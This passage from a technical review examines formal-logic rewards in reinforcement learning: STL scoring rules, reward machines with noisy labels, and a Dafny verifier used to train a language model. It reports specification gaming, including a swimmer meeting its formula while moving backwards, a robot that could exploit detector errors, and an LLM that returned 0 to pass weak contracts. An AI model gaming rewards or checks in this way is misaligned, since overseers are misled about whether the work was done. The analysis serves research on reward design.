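| Driving: below maximum speed | 0.99 | 0.36 |
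| Driving: above minimum speed | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Driving: smooth commands | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Following: minimum distance | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Following: maximum distance | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Lander: spin within limit | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ant: small joint commands | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Ant: forward speed | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Berducci and colleagues conclude that comfort requirements helped in all the tasks. The gains were large for the walkers and for the ant's joint commands. The lander and cart-pole hardly changed, because both versions were already comfortable. In the driving tasks, some requirements improved at the expense of others. The ant almost never walked at the required speed, even when its reward included that requirement.

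The comparison includes only comfort scores, so it cannot show whether training for comfort reduced safety or task completion. The driving results suggest that it did. The car trained with comfort drove below the minimum speed of 2 metres a second about half the time. An episode lasts 300 steps, so if each step is a tenth of a second, as in the preprint, the car has 30 seconds for its lap. To finish the longer of the two training tracks, 51.65 metres, in that time, it must average 1.7 metres a second.

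A slow car could therefore run out of time, which is consistent with the success table. The HPRS car stayed safe but did not finish in 24% of episodes. The same happened in 21% and 30% of laps for the cars trained on the two weighted sums, which also reward comfort. The car trained on the expert reward crashed more often but finished every lap in which it did not crash. The HPRS humanoid was safe but unfinished in 25% of episodes, and it met its forward speed requirement only 1% of the time. The unfinished episodes may thus be a milder form of the over-caution in the TLTL agents, even though HPRS ranks the target above comfort.

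Berducci and colleagues also ran HPRS driving policies on real one-tenth-scale cars. One car completed a lap, and another followed a leading vehicle. They report no success rate for these drives and did not test policies trained on the other rewards on real cars. The demonstration therefore shows that HPRS policies can work outside the simulator, but not how they compare there with policies trained on the other rewards.

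## Six simulated robots: one formula, five scoring rules

The minimum rule, a reward that came too late, or both might have made the TLTL agents in the previous experiment over-cautious. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, varied only the scoring rule. They wrote one STL formula for each of six simulated robots, scored it by five rules and trained an agent on each version with SAC. The article extends their 2023 conference paper, *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*.

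### The robots and their formulas

The robots are standard test cases in reinforcement learning: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant, a humanoid, a "half-cheetah" that runs in a flat plane, and a swimmer made of three jointed segments. The simulator's goal for each is to move forward as fast as possible, without falling if the robot can fall. For the hopper, Singh and Saha wrote

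◇[0,15] (speed > 0.5) ∧ □[0,20] (height > 0.7 ∧ |angle| < 1).

The numbers in square brackets count time steps. At every step, the agent receives a reward computed from the most recent part of the episode. The hopper satisfies the formula if it exceeded a speed of 0.5 at some moment in the last 15 steps and stayed upright for the last 20. The other formulas have the same form, except that the half-cheetah's has no safety part. None of the formulas requires the robot to go as fast as possible.

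Singh and Saha tested each trained agent in 100 episodes. They measured the distance covered, whether the safety part held throughout, and the margin, which is the average robustness under the classical rule, regardless of which rule the agent trained on. They also recorded the simulator's hand-written reward, which mostly counts forward speed and, for robots that can fall, adds points for each step they stay upright. No agent trained on distance or on the hand-written reward, so both are independent measures.

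### Shadowing and four alternatives to the minimum

Shadowing matters for these robots because their safety margins are capped. A robot with a safety margin of 0.3 scores 0.3 under the classical rule whether its speed margin is 0.3 or 0.9. The ant must keep its height between 0.2 and 1, so neither its safety margin nor its classical reward can exceed 0.4.

The other four rules let every part affect the score:

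- **AGM** (arithmetic-geometric mean) adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1 if all margins are positive. Otherwise it averages the negative margins and counts the positive ones as 0.
- **LSE** (log-sum-exponential) is a smooth approximation of the minimum, −ln(e^−a + e^−b) for two margins a and b.
- **SoftMax** is a weighted average that gives the smallest margin by far the most weight.
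- **SSS** (smoothened summation subtraction), Singh and Saha's own rule, is (sum of the margins − δ × erf(0.3δ)) ÷ n. Here n is the number of margins, δ is the gap between the largest and the smallest, and erf is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1.

SSS is therefore an average with a penalty for uneven margins. Applying the published definitions to four invented robots gives these scores:

| Rule | Slow, upright (speed 0.1, safety 0.3) | Faster, upright (0.3, 0.3) | Fastest, upright (0.9, 0.3) | Fastest, unsafe (0.9, −0.1) |
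|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| AGM | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| LSE | −0.50 | −0.39 | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| SoftMax | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| SSS | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

AGM and SSS reward the extra speed. SoftMax does so only while the two margins are close. With a safety margin of 0.3, its score peaks at 0.33 when the speed margin is about 0.43 and then falls towards 0.30, so a robot that speeds up further loses a little reward. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who introduced the rule in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), point out that any rule with all the properties they wanted must sometimes behave this way.

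### What SSS gives up

The classical rule is sound, meaning that its score is negative exactly when the trajectory violates the formula. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) notes that LSE is not sound. SSS is not sound either, since the unsafe robot in the table violates its formula but scores 0.24.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no rule can be sound, smooth (small changes in the margins never change its slope abruptly) and idempotent (equal margins of 0.3 score 0.3) at once. If one margin is 0 and the other is positive, soundness and continuity force the score to be 0. So when both margins are 0, raising either one alone has no effect. If the rule is smooth, raising both by the same tiny amount must then change the score by much less than that amount, but idempotence requires the score to rise by exactly that amount. Varnai and Dimarogonas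 gave up some smoothness, while Singh and Saha gave up soundness.

Singh and Saha argue that soundness is irrelevant when the score serves only as a reward, because training on the negative scores of a formula too strict for any robot to satisfy could still lead to the right behaviour. That is a fair point about the sign of the reward, but the ranking also changes. The unsafe robot scores 0.24, while the slow, upright robot, which satisfies the formula, scores 0.19. An agent choosing between these two policies would learn to break the safety rule, as it might under a badly weighted sum.

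Even the placement of brackets affects the score. At the first step of one hopper episode, Singh and Saha report margins of −0.44 for speed, 0.52 for height and 0.90 for angle. If SSS combines all three at once, the score is +0.13. If it combines height and angle first and then combines the result with speed, the score is −0.08. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the first rewards the hopper at this step and the second penalizes it. The scores can differ because SSS removes shadowing while keeping idempotence, and, as *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) notes, such a rule cannot also be associative, meaning unaffected by grouping.

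*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives another way to guarantee that a trained agent satisfies its formula. It turns an STL formula into a reward machine whose maximum total reward is 1, and any policy that earns this maximum satisfies the formula with probability 1.

### Robots that stayed safe and went nowhere

Each cell gives the average distance covered, then the number of test episodes out of 100 that met the safety part.

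| Robot | Classical | AGM | LSE | SoftMax | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 307.66 | 406.29 | 111.86 | 471.29 | 541.90 |
| Hopper | 12.08 / 99 | 12.72 / 0 | 0.02 / 0 | 13.99 / 100 | 17.25 / 100 |
| Ant | 34.97 / 99 | 40.04 / 100 | 0.32 / 100 | 38.61 / 100 | 85.03 / 100 |
| Walker | 8.56 / 99 | −0.07 / 0 | −0.08 / 0 | −4.53 / 94 | 18.71 / 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.59 / 100 | 0.78 / 100 | 0.25 / 100 | 0.05 / 3 | 7.18 / 99 |
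| Humanoid | 6.66 / 99 | 18.43 / 100 | 2.25 / 100 | 7.94 / 100 | 26.79 / 100 |

SSS gave the longest distance for every robot, and its robots were almost always safe, so the ranking problem did not show up in these tests. One likely reason is that the standard simulator ends an episode when a hopper, walker, ant or humanoid falls, so a fallen robot can't keep collecting reward for speed.

A swimmer could pass the safety test without swimming forward. Under three of the rules, the swimmers barely moved or drifted backwards, yet each passed 100 times out of 100, since a swimmer that hardly moves easily keeps its joints within limits. The SoftMax swimmer swam in a U shape, ended where it began and passed 3 times out of 100.

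The definition of LSE suggests why its swimmer stayed in place. The safety part combines 63 conditions, one for each of three joint angles at each of 21 steps. When all 63 have the same margin, LSE subtracts ln 63 ≈ 4.1 from it, so a perfectly straight swimmer scores about −3.1 for safety. The same rule adds ln 16 ≈ 2.8 to the "eventually" part, so a motionless swimmer scores about +2.7 for speed. Because the safety score is so much lower, only about 0.3% of any gain in speed reaches the reward.

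The SoftMax walker ended 4.5 units behind its start and stayed upright in 94 episodes. It earned 414 points from the simulator's hand-written reward because that reward gives a point for every step upright. The humanoid's version gives 5 points per step, so the LSE humanoid earned 5,060 points while travelling 2.25 units. The SSS humanoid travelled 26.79 units and earned 7,055. The hand-written reward is a useful outside check here, but a robot can earn much of it by standing still.

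### A swimmer that satisfied its formula backwards

For agents trained on the classical rule, the margin is the average of their training reward, so it can be used to separate gaming from learning failure, which most of the earlier experiments could not do.

| Robot | Margin, classical agent | Margin, SSS agent | Distance, classical agent | Distance, SSS agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12.08 | 17.25 |
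| Ant | 0.32 | 0.30 | 34.97 | 85.03 |
| Walker | 0.71 | 0.59 | 8.56 | 18.71 |
| Swimmer | 0.37 | 0.37 | −1.59 | 7.18 |
| Humanoid | 0.28 | 0.27 | 6.66 | 26.79 |

The classical agents satisfied their formulas about as well as the SSS agents but covered far less ground. The clearest case is the classical swimmer, which earned a training reward as high as the successful swimmer's score on the same scale but finished behind its starting point. By this report's definition, the swimmer gamed its reward, which was a temporal logic formula under the standard scoring rule.

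A swimmer can satisfy the formula by rocking, because the formula requires a forward speed above 0.1 only at some moment in the last 15 steps. Suppose the swimmer moves forward at 0.5 for eight steps, then backward at 0.6 for eight steps, and repeats. Every window contains a forward reading of 0.5, so the speed part always scores 0.4 under the classical rule, while a swimmer that moves steadily forward at 0.2 scores only 0.1. A step lasts 0.04 seconds, so after 1,000 steps the rocking swimmer is about 2 units behind its start. Rocking fits both of the swimmer's numbers, but it is an inference, because Singh and Saha publish no record of the swimmer's speed.

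SSS reverses this ranking, scoring the steady swimmer 0.1 and the rocking one about −0.13, because it treats "eventually" almost as an average over the window. The negative score is logically wrong, since the rocking swimmer satisfies the formula. The averaging still helps here because average forward speed is much closer to what the designers wanted, and it is also what the simulator's hand-written reward measures.

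A robot's behavior depends on the scoring rule as well as the formula. The rule determines how much more reward a fast robot gets than a slow one and whether a lurch counts as progress, and someone has to design it. SSS also has two numbers to tune. Singh and Saha chose them after experiments on the hopper, and their plots of distance covered by all six robots support the choice. They took the settings for LSE and SoftMax from earlier papers, so some of SSS's lead may come from tuning.

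Other comparisons also find that the rule matters, but they disagree about which is best. Varnai and Dimarogonas had a simulated robot learn to visit two regions repeatedly, with 25 runs per rule. Without extra guidance, the classical rule led to a workable solution in 84% of runs, SoftMax in 60% and a version of AGM in 48%. With even weak guidance, classical and SoftMax both reached 100%, and SoftMax got there faster. In *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization*, Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2021) tuned a simulated arm's movements on one formula under six rules. With one optimizer, between 10% and 30% of attempts met every constraint, depending on the rule. With another, no rule exceeded 7%, and a different rule did best.

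### Raising the hopper's speed threshold

Singh and Saha also kept the SSS rule and changed only the threshold in "eventually above ε" in the hopper's formula. The second column below, calculated from their definitions, gives the reward per step for a hopper that stands still at its starting height.

| Threshold ε | Reward for standing still | Distance | Safe episodes | Simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
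| 0.1 | +0.20 | 15.91 | 100 of 100 | 2,985 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 20.67 | 100 of 100 | 3,579 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.02 | 0 of 100 | 3.07 |
| 2 | −1.66 | −0.02 | 0 of 100 | 3.07 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 made the hopper go further, but at 1 it never moved forward. Singh and Saha explain that a high threshold forces the hopper to jump forward so fast that it falls, which doesn't fit the distances. A simulator reward of 3.07, at a point per step upright, means that its episodes lasted about six steps, or a twentieth of a second. Even a limp hopper would need about 40 steps to drop to the height limit, so this one probably threw itself over.

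The reward gives the hopper a reason to fall early. If a fall also ended the episode during training, as it does in the standard simulator, a hopper that stood for 100 steps at ε = 1 would lose 60 points, while one that fell after six would lose fewer than 4. Hopping well would have earned more than either, but the agent would have had to discover it first. Under a hand-written reward, Weihing and Eivazi's robot arm similarly collided at once to stop its penalties.

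If this reading is right, it also weakens the argument that soundness, and with it the sign of the reward, doesn't matter. An agent that can end the episode can learn to do so early if the formula's scores stay negative for too long.

### No hand-written baseline, and two results for the half-cheetah

Neither the journal article nor the conference paper, which Singh and Saha posted in full in 2022, reports training an agent on the simulator's hand-written reward. The journal article does use a ready-made hopper controller from Stable-Baselines, a public library of learning algorithms, but only to produce 200 steps of data for a plot of the five rules. The experiment compares logical rewards only with one another, so it can't show whether the hand-written reward would have led to more or less gaming than any of them.

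The 100 test episodes also show little about how much results vary between training runs. Singh and Saha report the variation between episodes of the same trained controller, and they do not say how many times they repeated the training. Their two results for the half-cheetah after a million training steps with SSS disagree. The main comparison gives a distance of 541.90, but a second table, on longer training, gives 416.11. If the second figure is right, SSS did worse on this robot than SoftMax, which reached 471.29. Even after two million steps, the half-cheetah in the second table averaged only 464.33.

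The two half-cheetahs may not have had the same formula. The main comparison reports a margin of 12.04, which is plausible for a robot running at about that speed. The second table reports 200.42, which is too large to come from a running speed but close to half the distance covered, the average position of a robot that runs steadily from its starting point. The margins for longer training fit the same pattern. Singh and Saha's discussion of the threshold test also treats the hopper's variable as distance, although their main formula for the hopper uses speed, and the time windows in that test are shorter. The code may therefore have scored distance in some experiments and speed in others. Scoring distance from the start would be a small change to the formula, but it would remove most of the gain from rocking in place.

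## Reward machine experiments and their dependence on labels

In the best-known reward machine experiments, every agent on a given task trained on the same reward and only the learning method differed, whereas Singh and Saha varied the reward between their agents.

### One reward, several learning methods

Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent learns faster when it can use the machine's structure as well as its rewards. They compared three main learners:

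- The baseline observes the machine's state alongside its own and otherwise learns in the ordinary way.
- CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) also works out, after each real step, what that step would have earned in every other state of the machine. A robot that enters the office without coffee learns from the same step what it would earn with coffee.
- HRM, a hierarchical method, learns a separate policy for each change of state, such as getting from "no coffee yet" to "has coffee".

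They tested these learners on errands in the office grid (60 trials) and on crafting tasks in a grid modelled on Minecraft (ten maps, six trials each). They also tested them in a box where the agent must touch bouncing coloured balls in a set order (ten maps, two trials each), and on two running tasks for the simulated half-cheetah (20 runs each). CRM and HRM beat the baseline throughout.

In one task, the half-cheetah had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps and HRM about six. The baseline did no better than random movement after 30 million steps. HRM completed fewer laps because it trained each stretch of the run separately, so its cheetah arrived at full speed and overshot, while CRM's slowed down in time.

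These results concern the speed and quality of learning and cannot show a change in gaming, because no agent trained on a hand-written reward. Any loophole in the reward machine would have been open to all the learners, and a faster learner would, if anything, have found it sooner.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested potential shaping that a program computes from the machine alone. In the coffee errand, this shaping doesn't make breaking a decoration better than wandering, although one of its rewards looks like a loophole. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaped machine gives the robot 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee. It also gives 0.09 for every step on which nothing happens, which adds up to 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 for wandering forever. The two are therefore worth the same, as they were before shaping, and delivering the coffee is worth more than either. The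 shaping rewards cancel because, unlike in HPRS, every ending has a potential of zero.

### A false label advances the machine

A reward machine can reward the wrong behaviour if its labelling function makes mistakes. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for bringing a package home. The machine has two states, "no package" and "has package", and moves from the first to the second when a detector outputs the label "package collected". The shelf with the package is ten steps from home. A doormat two steps from home in the other direction sometimes triggers the same label.

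Fetching the package takes 20 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.95 it is worth 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38. The robot can also stand on the doormat until the detector makes a mistake and then walk home. It observes the reward machine's state, so it can tell when to leave.

| Chance of a false report at each step on the doormat | Value of waiting on the doormat | Value of fetching the package |
|---|---|---|
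| 100% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Even if the detector is right 95% of the time on the doormat, the robot earns the most reward by waiting there. This is specification gaming, because the robot collects its reward without delivering a package.

Waiting works because the detector can make a new error at each step. If the doormat instead fooled the detector throughout some episodes and never in others, checking it a second time would not help. The robot would then do best to check the doormat once if it fooled the detector in more than about 13% of episodes, and otherwise not at all. Random errors at each step are therefore easier to exploit than equally common errors that last a whole episode.

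False detections can also trigger a hand-written reward that uses the same detector, but the reward machine's memory makes the problem worse. A rule that rewards the robot for being at home while the detector reports a package can fail only if the detector is wrong at home, whereas the machine stores a false report from anywhere. A formula such as "eventually the robot has the package" has the same problem, because "eventually" keeps the highest reading so far.

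### Experiments with unreliable detectors

Nodari and Cerutti found in 2023 that existing reward machine algorithms cope badly with errors in the labels. The most detailed experiments on the problem come from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. Their agents could not see the true labels and had to estimate the machine's state with an unreliable detector. They compared three ways of doing this:

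- Naive treats the detector's best guess as fact.
- IBU (independent belief updating) keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- TDM (temporal dependency modelling) estimates the machine's state from the whole history, so it can take into account that repeated readings of the same thing are linked.

They also trained one agent with access to the true labels and another that had a memory but did not use the reward machine. In a small gold-mining grid, they set the detector's probabilities by hand. In the other three domains, they used neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour as detectors, and the learning curves average eight runs. TDM did about as well as the agent with the true labels in every domain, while the memory-only agent made little progress in any.

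| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to a depot | Digs up worthless pyrite nearby and leaves | Digs in the same place repeatedly | Digs in several places |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, where it cannot see the light | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure three kitchen chores are done, then leave the house | Enters and does the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

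IBU makes the same repeated-reading error as in the doormat example. If a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there twice raises IBU's estimate to 51%, and ten digs raise it to 97%, although the digs after the first change nothing. In the kitchen, each chore has a one in three chance of being done already. After ten steps outside the door, IBU's estimate of the chance that all three are done is about 95%, while the true chance is 1 in 27, or about 4%.

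These behaviours are learning failures, because Li, Chen and colleagues computed the training rewards from the true labels. The agent outside the kitchen wrongly estimated that the work was done, but it was not rewarded for that estimate. If the detector had determined the reward, wandering outside the kitchen would have been a successful exploit. Li, Chen and colleagues' proof that the choice of detector does not change the best policy also depends on computing rewards from the true labels.

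In the fourth domain, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and the detectors were least certain when the car was at the edge of touching range. Because only a real touch earned the reward, the agents learned to drive closer, which made the labels more reliable. If the reward had been based on the detectors, an agent would have gained from going wherever their mistakes were in its favour.

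Li, Chen and colleagues suggest training without true rewards as future work. They did not train any agent on a hand-written reward, and they describe the unintended behaviours without counting them. They found that GPT-4o, with no extra training, labelled the traffic light scenes almost as well as their purpose-built detector, so such models are a tempting replacement for true labels.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the machine itself from noisy labels. The method learns a new machine whenever the current one does not fit the outcome of an attempt, and it adds guiding rewards based on the agent's estimate of the machine's state. It performed about as well as methods with a hand-built machine and better than a neural network with a memory. But it also depends on a signal that the noisy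 detector cannot corrupt, since the environment still correctly indicates whether the agent reached the goal. An earlier paper on the same method, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), cites research on deliberate attacks against reward machine agents, in which an adversary can tamper with the labels.

### Graded monitors against hand-written rewards

Adalat and Belardinelli compared logical rewards with hand-written ones in 12 environments. They trained agents on each environment's hand-written reward, on a Boolean monitor and on a quantitative monitor. A monitor evaluates a formula at every step and gives the result as a reward. The Boolean monitor outputs 0 or 1, while the quantitative monitor outputs a grade between 0 and 1, using the minimum and maximum rules. The researchers repeated training 500 times in each gridworld and ten times on each control task, and judged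 every agent by a task-completion score that they had not used in training.

The hand-written reward had the highest score in nine environments, the quantitative monitor in two and the Boolean monitor in one. These are some of the average scores:

| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
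| Lunar Lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

Graded rewards clearly work better than Boolean ones, especially on Acrobot. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that, unlike their formulas, some hand-written rewards use information the agent cannot observe.

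The hidden score is less independent of the formulas than it appears. In the modified cart-pole task, where the cart must also reach a position of 2, the score averages the same two quantities as the formulas, balance and progress to the goal. In the printed definition, progress is the cart's position divided by 2, so it keeps rising beyond the goal and reaches 1.2 at the edge of the track. Unless the code caps progress at 1, a cart that overshoots gets both a higher reward and a higher score.

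Island Navigation, Conveyor Belt and Sokoban come from the same safety suite as the boat race, but Adalat and Belardinelli report only the completion score. They do not report how many agents fell in the water, broke the vase or pushed the box into a corner.

This matters most for Island Navigation, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping in the water. The formulas give a weight of 100 to "never in the water", 50 to "eventually at the goal" and −1 to every step. A monitor gives its reward at each step, so if the code follows the printed formulas, an agent earns 99 per step for staying out of the water. Reaching the goal adds 50 but ends the episode. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, walking to a goal five steps away gives a discounted return of about 438, while staying on dry land for all 100 steps gives about 990. The best policy under this logical reward would therefore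 never reach the goal.

The results fit this explanation. Both monitor agents settled on a worse policy than the hand-written reward produced, after an average of 71 and 144 episodes compared with 1,302. An agent would get a completion score of 76% by ending every episode on dry land about three squares from the goal, but it would get a similar score by reaching the goal three times in four and drowning the fourth time. Counting unfinished episodes and drownings separately would show which happened. The printed formulas may also contain mistakes, since the ones for Frozen Lake give a weight of −10 to never falling in a hole.

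### Reward machines with Signal Temporal Logic

Two papers from 2026 combine reward machines with STL. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas to define the events that move a machine from one state to the next. In their first experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door in grids of seven sizes, with five training runs per reward and size. Some agents trained on the environment's own reward, which is close to 1 for opening the door quickly and 0 for failing. Others trained on a two-stage reward machine and could see which stage it was in.

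On the largest grid, agents trained with the reward machine averaged 0.98 on the environment's reward, while agents trained on the environment's reward itself averaged 0.20. The 0.20 average and its spread of 0.44 match five runs in which one agent opens the door and four never do. Read the same way, the figures for all grid sizes imply that 21 of 35 runs succeeded with the environment's reward and all 35 with the machine. The unsuccessful agents earned no reward, so they had failed to learn the task. The experiment therefore shows that the machine helped agents learn, but it could not reveal any effect on gaming.

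In the second experiment, the logical reward caused an unwanted behaviour. A cart had to balance its pole while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The reward machine gave 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A and 10 while it was in B. Some agents reached A and stayed there, collecting 2 per step. Their total reward was about 800, against about 3,000 for the full task, so they had got stuck partway through the task and were not maximising their reward.

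Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then wrote a formula for this behaviour, which is true if the cart stays left of the centre for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. A second machine ended the episode when the formula became true. With it, all ten training runs reached about 3,000. The repair worked, but it relied on people seeing the exploit and describing it, as Osei did with the rugs. The formula also covers only the left side of the track, so a cart that visited A and then parked just right of the centre would still earn 2 per step. The researchers did not train a cart on a hand-written reward for this task.

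The third experiment, on a simulated highway, comes closest to counting unwanted behaviour. Every 100,000 training steps, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues ran 100 test episodes and checked formulas for events such as following another car too closely for ten steps. But they compared only versions of the same reward machine with different rewards and penalties. Training an agent on the simulator's own reward, which favours speed and avoiding collisions, would have provided the missing comparison with a hand-written reward.

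The other paper, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, builds reward machines from formulas and adds a clock to track time limits. Its agents learned faster and satisfied long formulas more often than agents trained on robustness. The paper compares only logical rewards, and it measures satisfaction rate and robustness, neither of which can show that a formula left something out.

### Gaits for four-legged robots

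Walking robots would be a good test because gait designers often write long rewards by hand. However, a literature search in December 2026 found no study that trained a walking robot on both a reward machine and a separately designed hand-written gait reward. *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies* (DeFazio and Zhang, 2021) comes closest, training a simulated four-legged robot to trot, pace and bound, with five runs per gait. For trotting, a two-state machine records which diagonal pair of feet was last in the air and gives a bonus when the robot switches to the other pair.

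Three of the four comparison agents received the same rewards as the reward machine agent but lacked the machine's memory. The fourth was rewarded for distance covered minus energy used, with no term for gait. The reward machine agent learned faster than all four except in pacing, where a comparison agent that could observe its foot contacts did about as well. The reward machine agent's advantage over the first three comes from the memory, because they received the same rewards.

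The published reward also has a possible loophole similar to the one in the boat race. The bonus is 10,000 × tanh(distance moved forward in that step), while other steps earn only the distance in metres, minus a small energy penalty. A robot that moves forward 2 centimetres as it switches feet earns 200, and it loses only about 0.02 if it slides back 2 centimetres on the next step. A robot that steps in place, rocking forward at each switch and back in between, could therefore earn almost as much as one that trots across the room. It is uncertain whether a robot could learn this movement, but if it did, the distance covered would reveal it and the reward curves that DeFazio and Zhang use for their comparison would not.

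Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, compare a logical reward with hand-written ones, but they use STL formulas instead of a reward machine. Their simulated robot was meant to walk at low speeds, trot at medium speeds and bound at high speeds. The robot trained on the formulas followed speed commands well across the whole range and matched the intended gaits much more closely than the comparison robots.

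The formulas describe those gaits explicitly, with thresholds fitted to 50 recorded runs for each speed range. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues describe typical hand-written rewards as covering speed, energy and posture. A robot that trots at every speed may fully satisfy such a reward, so the difference in gait reflects what the designers specified and is not evidence of gaming.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) compares STL formulas with reward code for a four-legged robot, both written by language models instead of a human designer. The clearest difference between the two appeared at high speeds. With formulas from the model Qwen 3.6 that did not prescribe a gait, the robot failed at 1.6 metres per second and above, while formulas from the same model that prescribed gaits worked at every speed tested.

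## Language models rewarded by a program verifier

Researchers also use formal rewards to train language models that write programs. Here the formal description is a contract, which relates a program's inputs to its outputs and so needs no temporal logic. Most of these experiments use Dafny, a programming language in which the contract is written alongside the code. A "requires" clause limits the inputs that the program has to handle, and an "ensures" clause states what must be true of the result. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every allowed input. The proof often needs hints, such as loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.

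Researchers have the model write several answers to the same task, then give a reward of 1 to each answer the verifier accepts and 0 to the rest. They train the model on these rewards with GRPO, the method used in the boat race experiments with language models.

The usual alternative to a verifier is to run the program on tests, which cover only some inputs. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that should have written custom code for graphics processors but passed the tests by calling ready-made modules. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that fetches the correct fix from the internet. A verifier covers all allowed inputs, but it can only check the requirements written in the contract.

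### A model that learned to satisfy weak contracts

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on programming problems in Dafny. There were 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks. Each gave the model a description in English, a contract and an empty program body to fill in. The model wrote eight answers per training task, and each answer earned

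- 1 if it compiled and the verifier accepted it,
- 0.1 if it compiled but the verifier did not accept it,
- 0 otherwise.

Tan expected some cheating, so an automatic check gave 0 to any answer that changed the contract or bypassed the proof, for example with the statement "assume false", from which the verifier can derive anything.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, a score of 0.581 means the verifier accepted between 53% and 58% of the answers. By the end of training, the validation reward had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had reached 0.752.

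Tan then looked at the answers to five validation tasks, logged at every checkpoint. The accepted programs were short, often a single line, and the model soon repeated almost the same text from one checkpoint to the next. Tan measured this repetition as the similarity between each answer and the final answer to the same task, which rose towards 1 early in training. Only the early rise is informative, because the similarity has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint. A model that had found a good short solution would also repeat itself, so the contracts are better evidence.

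One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, has a name and inputs that match a contest problem. That problem asks for the smallest box size that lets k equal boxes hold n cowbells, with at most two per box. For cowbells of sizes 3, 5 and 7 and two boxes, the answer is 8, because 3 and 5 can share a box. The Dafny contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0 for every input.

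The verifier correctly accepted this program, because it had to prove that the result is never negative, and 0 is not negative. But a box of size 0 holds no cowbells, so the program is useless. Like the simulated swimmer that satisfied its formula while drifting backwards, it earned the full reward without doing the task. One ordinary test with the three cowbells above would have revealed the problem.

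In another task, the model had to compute the area left over on a farm of a by b units. The file already contained a helper function that returned a × b − a − b + 1, and the contract required the result to equal that function's output. The model's program called the function. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but the program gives the right area for every farm. The flaw is in the training task, from which the model learned to copy an answer instead of working one out.

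Some leakage of this kind is hard to avoid, because an exact contract for a one-line calculation more or less has to state the calculation. A contract for sorting, however, can require that the result be in order and contain the same items as the input, without revealing how to sort.

Tan's formal definition of a hack covers only accepted programs that alter the contract or use a forbidden shortcut, so it excludes both examples. Tan also does not report how many of the 265 validation tasks had weak or leaky contracts, so the share of the 0.581 that came from exploits is unknown.

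### Filtering the contracts

Tan tried to fix this by removing bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks from a wider benchmark on their difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Tan kept 1,149 of them, including only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. The same training recipe then did much worse, and held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

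Tan considers the lower score more accurate. That is plausible, but the score may also have fallen because the filter removed easy tasks and the model had to answer in a new format. Testing the first trained model on the filtered tasks would have helped separate these causes, but Tan reports no such test.

A third run used a larger model with 30 billion parameters, allowed up to four attempts per task, and showed the model the verifier's error messages after each failure. The penalty for tampering was now 0.5. By the end, the model solved 31.1% of held-out tasks within four attempts. In the training logs, about half of the episodes that began with a failed attempt ended in empty or nearly empty programs. An empty program that compiles earns 0.1, the same as a proof that is one step short. Success on the fourth attempt still earns 0.42, so these episodes are learning failures, but the reward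 gave the model little reason to keep its half-finished work.

### When the model writes the contract

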